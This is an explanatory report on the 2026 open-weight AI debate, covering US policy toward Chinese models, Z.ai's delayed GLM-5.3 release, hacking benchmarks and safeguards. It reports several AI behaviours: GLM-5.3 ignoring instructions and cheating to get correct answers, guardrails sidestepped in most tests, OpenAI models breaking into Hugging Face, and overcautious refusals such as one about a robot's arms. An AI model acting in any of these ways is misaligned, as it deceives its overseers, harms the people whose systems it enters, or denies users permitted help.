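On 28 July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, published a second letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing the most advanced research. Many commentators treated the two letters as opposites, but Tim Scott, writing for the left-wing site Truthout, argued that they had more in common than their authors noticed, because both left the ownership of AI unchanged.

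Scott argues that publishing weights gives people "access to a corporate product without transferring ownership". Like Widder and colleagues in 2024, Scott objects that a few companies still control the computing power. Four of them (Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google) signed the letter on open weights. The workers who label data and check answers, many of them in poor countries, gain no say over what they help to build. Slowing research would not help them either, and would let the largest companies help write their own rules. Scott also noticed that Google, Meta and OpenAI had signed one letter while some of their employees signed the other. A company can gain both from spreading ordinary models widely and from keeping the most powerful ones to itself.

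This describes Meta and OpenAI well, and Scott is right that neither letter gives the public any power to refuse. But it is a weaker argument against open weights. Scott grants that they may bring researchers and organizations in poorer countries "some genuine independence" and make it easier to adapt models to local languages. A hospital in Nairobi choosing between renting Claude and adapting Qwen can't wait for public ownership of data centres.

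Alex Gladstein, who trains activists to use AI at the Human Rights Foundation, cares much more about that kind of independence. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Gladstein (2026) imagines a dissident planning a protest. If she asks ChatGPT or Claude for help, the company can read her messages, a spy or rogue employee could steal them, and a government could demand them. She may also lack a bank card that the company accepts. Running a model on her own laptop would let her keep her plans there.

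Gladstein's argument concerns a user who could go to prison if somebody read her questions, whereas Hartford's argument from ownership concerned a user who didn't want a machine to refuse him. Gladstein's argument applies equally to a model with all its safety tuning intact. It is probably the strongest case for open weights as a matter of freedom, because no promise from a closed company can give her the same protection.

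Gladstein's argument is still compatible with controls on the most capable models. Gladstein admits that models small enough for a phone are too weak for the assistants activists need, while K3 needs a rack of expensive chips. Activists need something in between that runs on a good laptop, and Amodei's tests would probably exempt most models of that size. A broad American ban would threaten activists more than those tests would, because many good small models are Chinese and Hugging Face, as an American company, might have to remove them.

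Gladstein also writes as though the top American AI companies opposed open weights, but by November two of the three had signed a letter in favour of them and the third had rejected a ban. A fairer complaint would be that they support open weights in general while keeping their own best models closed. A private model also isn't always trustworthy. CAISI had found that DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese government narratives more often than American models did, which would matter a lot to a dissident from Xinjiang.

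### What Washington had decided

By late November 2026, the United States had not banned Chinese open-weight models. A Reuters report of 20 November, carried by AsiaOne, said officials had "stopped short" of restricting or punishing the companies that make them. Officials had taken several smaller steps and were considering others.

| Measure | Whom it mainly affects | Status in late November 2026 |
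|---|---|---|
| Ban, sanctions or Entity List | Chinese developers and their American users | Considered, not adopted |
| Voluntary government review of advanced models | American developers | Published by early August, without open models |
| Limits on remote use of American chips | Chinese developers | Issued in November |
| Public disclosure of Chinese models | American companies that use them | Under discussion |
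| No Chinese models in federal contract work | Government contractors | Recommended by two House committees |
| Promotion of American open models | American developers and users | A bill was advancing in Congress |

The voluntary review was the administration's main policy on advanced AI that summer, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) described its treatment of open models as "hands-off". *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency jointly warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation. But *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that the executive branch had issued no comprehensive policy against it. Anthropic had meanwhile made distillation harder with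 technical measures such as stopping users from editing earlier parts of a conversation. The rules described in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) are close to one of Amodei's proposals. They restrict the use of American chips over the internet but do not restrict published models.

Congress wanted to go further, and The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. The two House committees that had investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor reported on 20 November. According to Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), their 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative and a bar on Chinese models in federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure. The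 committees accepted the letter's argument about national leadership but did not accept that Americans should be free to choose any open model.

The committees compared Chinese models with equipment from Huawei, which small American phone companies bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid $5 billion to replace. The comparison is only partly right, because a model running on an American server can't receive new instructions from its developer as a connected device might. Airbnb says it uses Chinese models only through American providers. But the weights could still contain hidden behaviour, and the committees are right that a renamed copy inside another product is harder to find than a radio on a tower. They also worry about dependence on the next version. Moonshot had already tightened its licence for K3, and Beijing had reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its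 best models. The committees had a further reason for alarm after GLM-5.3 proved better than K3 at hacking.

It is hard to know how much the letter influenced any of this. The administration did roughly what the signatories wanted, but it had dropped four restrictions in 2025 and spared DeepSeek in June, before the letter existed. It didn't want to upset Beijing, and Bessent was due to lead talks on AI with China in September. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* pointed out that an outright ban on files anyone can download would be nearly impossible to enforce. The best evidence for the letter's influence is indirect. Reuters' sources said the disclosure rule appealed to officials because it would avoid new restrictions that might anger Beijing or industry, and more than 200 companies had made their opposition to such restrictions clear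 in July.

A ban would also have inconvenienced the government. The three most used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in October were Chinese, and Reuters had reported a month earlier that an American government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations.

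## GLM-5.3 and the return of staged release

Three weeks after American companies published their letter in defence of open weights, a Chinese developer delayed releasing the weights of its best model. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said the model was so good at hacking that it needed about two weeks of further safety work before anyone could download it. Moonshot had left a similar gap between launching Kimi K3 in July and releasing its weights, but hadn't given safety as the reason. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed a model's weights for safety reasons, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

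### Two weeks in August

Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 faster in June. It gave paying subscribers access first, and The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) warned that using a hosted model "is not the same as holding the weights", but Z.ai released the weights within days under the MIT licence. In a post copied in the discussion thread *GLM 5.2 Is Out*, Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie called the model "a step closer to frontier intelligence for everyone" and added that the future of AI is open and "for the people".

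Z.ai again released the model to subscribers first with GLM-5.3, on plans starting at $18 a month. It also set up a tiered programme that gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. These partners presumably faced fewer restrictions on hacking tasks than ordinary subscribers. Semafor's *Anticipated release of China’s Z.ai model sparks cybersecurity fears* (2026) gave Friday 28 August as the release date for the weights, which were public by early September. As with GPT-2 in 2019, the delay gave defenders some time and ended in full release, but it lasted two weeks instead of nine months.

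Much of the useful work with outsiders seems to have happened before the two weeks began. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026), which uses Z.ai's older name, lists Tsinghua and Nankai universities and six security firms among the company's partners. They had already found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, including Android, Windows and macOS. The article rates more than 1,000 of the flaws as medium to high risk, while Axios calls them critical and high, so their severity is unclear. Z.ai also offered to scan the code of open-source projects for bugs, which is probably the most direct help the launch offered volunteers with no security budget.

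Z.ai described three protections for GLM-5.3: a system that screens risky requests, another that monitors the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals come with the downloaded weights, and users can train those away. Z.ai acknowledged at launch that it wouldn't be able to control how people changed or used the published model. Two more weeks of work could therefore make the hosted service much safer but the download only slightly safer.

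It is also hard to tell what the two-week delay changed. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives the time limits, software versions and randomness settings for its benchmark tests, but omits safeguards and the results of the safety evaluation. A hospital considering the model could learn how it scored at building attacks, but not how often it would refuse to build one. Publishing the safety results would have taken Z.ai little effort and would have let other developers judge whether a delay like this is worth copying.

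While the main model was still delayed, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. People had already been using Flash under the name "Ox Alpha", which hid who had made it. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) treats that trial as clever publicity, since users spent days guessing the model's maker.

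### A security review for very large companies

Flash had an MIT licence, but Z.ai wrote a new one for the full model. Brand and Lambert quote a clause covering companies that sell access to hosted models and, together with their affiliates, take in more than $10 billion a year. These companies must pass Z.ai's security review before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review involves, but must be reasonable in doing so.

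The review requirement looks like a rare licence term with a safety purpose, but it applies to the wrong people. It covers cloud companies with revenue above $10 billion, which already have security departments and are easy for the authorities to find, but not a criminal with a rented server. The clause could still do some good if Z.ai used it to make the largest hosts add filters, since many people will use GLM-5.3 through them. It could also help Z.ai delay a competitor. Brand and Lambert mainly object that the licence doesn't define "affiliates" in English, which leaves companies unsure whether the clause applies to them.

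The threshold is 500 times the $20 million in Kimi K3's licence, so nearly every hosting company can ignore it. That makes a purely commercial explanation less convincing here than it was for Moonshot, although Z.ai still had plenty of commercial reasons. It had listed its shares in Hong Kong in January, and by July the market valued it at about $65 billion, although its 2025 revenue was only $105 million. A company valued so far above its revenue benefits from being known for a model too capable to release immediately. The delay also let Z.ai sell hosted access for two weeks without competition from other hosts. Either advantage would have made a short delay attractive, but neither shows that the safety reason was false.

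### What the tests measured

Z.ai published results from several hacking tests. CyberGym measures how well a model finds and confirms known flaws in source code. ExploitBench uses the same 41 Chrome flaws that the American and British institutes used to test K3, and gives credit for each stage a model reaches in turning a flaw into an attack. ExploitGym is a larger test of the same kind of ability.

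| Model, with Z.ai's figures | CyberGym | ExploitBench | ExploitGym tasks solved in six hours, out of 869 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 77.2% | 24.4% | 39 |
| Kimi K3 | 80.0% | 32.2% | 70 |
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 54.4% | 130 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 78.0% | 247 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 76.5% | 293 |

Headlines about a Chinese model overtaking the Americans relied on the CyberGym column. GLM-5.3's lead there is 0.7 points, or about ten tasks out of 1,507, and Z.ai ran the test once. A second run could easily have reversed the order. (Some reports also name the Anthropic model in this comparison as Mythos 5, while the model card has Fable 5.)

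GLM-5.3 was somewhat better than GLM-5.2 at finding flaws and more than twice as good at exploiting them. Attackers need a working attack, while defenders mostly need to find and repair the flaw, though a working attack can help them prove that it is urgent. So although GLM-5.3 helps both sides, its largest improvement was in the skill that attackers need most.

Z.ai wrote in the model card that this ability "developed faster than we expected". The company had trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, but according to DeepLearning.AI's article, the model's skill at exploiting them then grew beyond what its designers had intended. All of the improvement came from further training the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights had been public since June. Another well-funded group could have attempted something similar without waiting for Z.ai, but would have had to build its own training tasks.

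Z.ai's scores look reliable, although a developer's own results deserve some suspicion. The American institute CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, three points below Z.ai's figure. NIST reported that CAISI measured 32% for K3, almost exactly what Z.ai found. CAISI also measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and made available only to trusted defenders. CAISI's and Z.ai's set-ups differed a little, but GLM-5.3 seems to have come close to Mythos Preview's level in about four months.

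### How long defenders had

The best estimate of the usual gap between open-weight and closed models came out in July, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute gave models 70 short tasks and five attempts at each. The easiest suited a technical person who knew little about security, and the hardest needed a specialist with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it.

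AISI also had each model make ten attempts at attacking the simulated company network that it later used to test K3. It estimates that the full attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Together, the results suggest that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

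AISI considers the network result weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has fewer network tests. AISI also didn't try to maximize the open models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. In a later analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a different index.

The gap matters to AISI because it gives people with access to the best closed models time to fix flaws. Z.ai's two-week delay was short by comparison. If defenders already have four to seven months, it adds roughly a tenth to their time. That helps a company that is about to ship a fix for a known flaw, but it does little for a hospital that takes a year to update its software.

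The gap helps only defenders who can also get the better model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organizations through the Project Glasswing programme, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program may not have been included, and would then have had to wait for a model like GLM-5.3.

### Safeguards before and after

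CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 show that Z.ai had trained the model to refuse hacking requests that reveal a bad purpose. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with hacking, each with an obviously malicious or unauthorized purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers added publicly known jailbreaks. It refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks they gave it, which involve the same sort of work without a stated bad purpose.

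Doing much better in this field is difficult because the same request may come from a criminal or from someone paid to stop criminals. That excuse is weaker for biology, where GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive questions more often than the American models did. But it resisted all 31 of the public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried. Vulnerability to hijacking had made DeepSeek-R1 risky for honest users.

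The main evidence on GLM-5.3's safeguards comes from Anthropic, a competitor of the model's developer, Z.ai. Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 29 September 2026) found that simple techniques got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but never worked on Claude with its safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues concluded that Z.ai had released the model "without meaningful safeguards to limit misuse", and that this significantly increased what malicious hackers could do. They accepted that defenders could also benefit.

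Anthropic sells the closed alternative, so it had a financial interest in this conclusion. The developer who writes jyn.dev, who had raised the same alarm about Flash, pointed this out but thought Anthropic was right anyway. The comparison with Claude is not quite even, because a closed model can have extra filters around it, but a criminal choosing a tool would make the same comparison. It also suggests that the refusals Z.ai had two weeks to strengthen were still easy to get around a month later.

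Others mostly confirmed the model's capabilities. In an assessment of 17 September, which Fasano and colleagues cite, CAISI had called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multistage attacks, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though still behind the leading closed ones. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attacks, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

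Irregular found a second problem, which affects users who mean no harm. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions and cheated to get correct answers (Pogorelec, 2026). A company using GLM-5.3 to look for weaknesses in its own network would want to be certain that the model stays inside that network.

Flash, the smaller model, may be the more worrying release. Le Fil IA (2026), a French news site, reports Anthropic's finding that Flash built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, and adds that versions with the protections removed were already circulating. The site uses software to write and publish its summaries without prior human review, so the figure should be treated with some caution. If it is about right, Z.ai released Flash without a safety delay even though Flash could already do some of the things that led Z.ai to delay the larger model.

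### The open shield

By August, Z.ai was justifying the publication of the weights as a way to protect everyone, whereas in June Tang had offered everyone intelligence. The company wrote on X that an open world can't have only "open attack surfaces" and "must also have an open shield". Protection is a better argument for publishing a model known to be good at hacking. It also explains why the delay had to be temporary, since people Z.ai won't serve can't use the model for defense until they can download the weights.

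When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's security team first tried to investigate with a leading American model, but its guardrails blocked the work, so the team switched to Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face complained that the American models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". CAISI criticized GLM-5.2 for helping with offensive work unless the user announces a malicious purpose, but that permissiveness was useful to Hugging Face.

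The Hugging Face example supports giving defenders a model that doesn't refuse their requests, but not necessarily releasing it to everyone. OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. If Hugging Face had already been registered, it might not have needed GLM-5.2. But a company under attack can't wait for its application to be approved, and a small firm in a country that American companies don't serve may never be approved. Either could run an open-weight model on its own machines without approval.

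Three days after the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to Z.ai's announcement and warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He also called the Hugging Face break-in "a watershed moment for cybersecurity", according to an article reposted by traeai. OpenAI's own models had carried out the break-in, which made his warning a little awkward but not necessarily wrong.

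OpenAI had signed the July letter in favour of open weights less than a month earlier. The letter opposed premature restrictions, and Brockman's warning is compatible with that if he was urging better defences. Still, a company can support open weights in general much more easily when the open model doesn't score within a few points of its own.

The main reply from the other side came from Nathan Lambert, who follows open models and writes the newsletter *Interconnects*. On 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. Blanco also reports the figures behind the alarm, with GLM-5.3 building exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

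Lambert's point counts against the more dramatic predictions, because somebody would have noticed within a month if a free model had made every network defenceless. But it is weak evidence that the model did no harm, because people who run GLM-5.3 privately leave no record with Z.ai, and victims often don't know which tools an attacker used. Attackers breached South Korean banks with a DeepSeek model around the time Lambert was writing, and the House committees described the breaches in November.

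The Next Web, writing about Tang's call for frontier AI to be open to all, concluded that there was "no clean empirical answer yet" about whether open or restricted models are riskier. A better test would count how many flaws defenders repaired with GLM-5.3 and how many flaws attackers exploited with it. Z.ai's list of 2,436 flaws is a start on counting repairs, though flaws on the list may not have been repaired, and nobody has a comparable list of flaws that attackers exploited.

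On the Hugging Face page for GLM-5.3, one user praised the model but made a more familiar complaint, that it refused more than GLM-5.2 had, in language "exactly like Claude's". The user guessed that Z.ai had trained it on Claude's answers without filtering out the refusals. If so, Anthropic's rules had spread to a Chinese model much as OpenAI's had to WizardLM in 2023. Another user had asked GLM-5.2 how strong a robot's arms would be in a squat, and it had refused on the grounds that such limbs were for killing machines.

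Someone else replied that for open-weight models "this is not an issue at all", presumably because people can remove the refusals. Anthropic's testers would have agreed that the refusals gave way easily. The model card listed about 410,000 downloads in a month, so users now decide which safeguards to keep on many copies of the model.

### Whether others copied it

Mistral came closest to Z.ai's approach with Large 4. It followed the same order, running a three-week hosted preview and outside hacking tests before releasing the weights in October, and it had the same main worry. But Mistral was still training the model during the preview, so it might have waited to release the weights anyway.

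Meta released Muse Spark Open the same month, but the company had begun delaying it before GLM-5.3 existed, and the delay had more to do with keeping its newest models to itself. OpenAI also delayed the gpt-oss weights for safety in 2025, without any example from China to follow.

Two similar releases within ten weeks, by companies on different continents, may be the start of a release norm, or the companies may have responded separately to the same alarming test results. So far there is no agreed length for the delay, no shared test that a model must pass, and no outside body that can ask for more time. Z.ai set its own deadline before the evaluation was finished, and released Flash without waiting for it.
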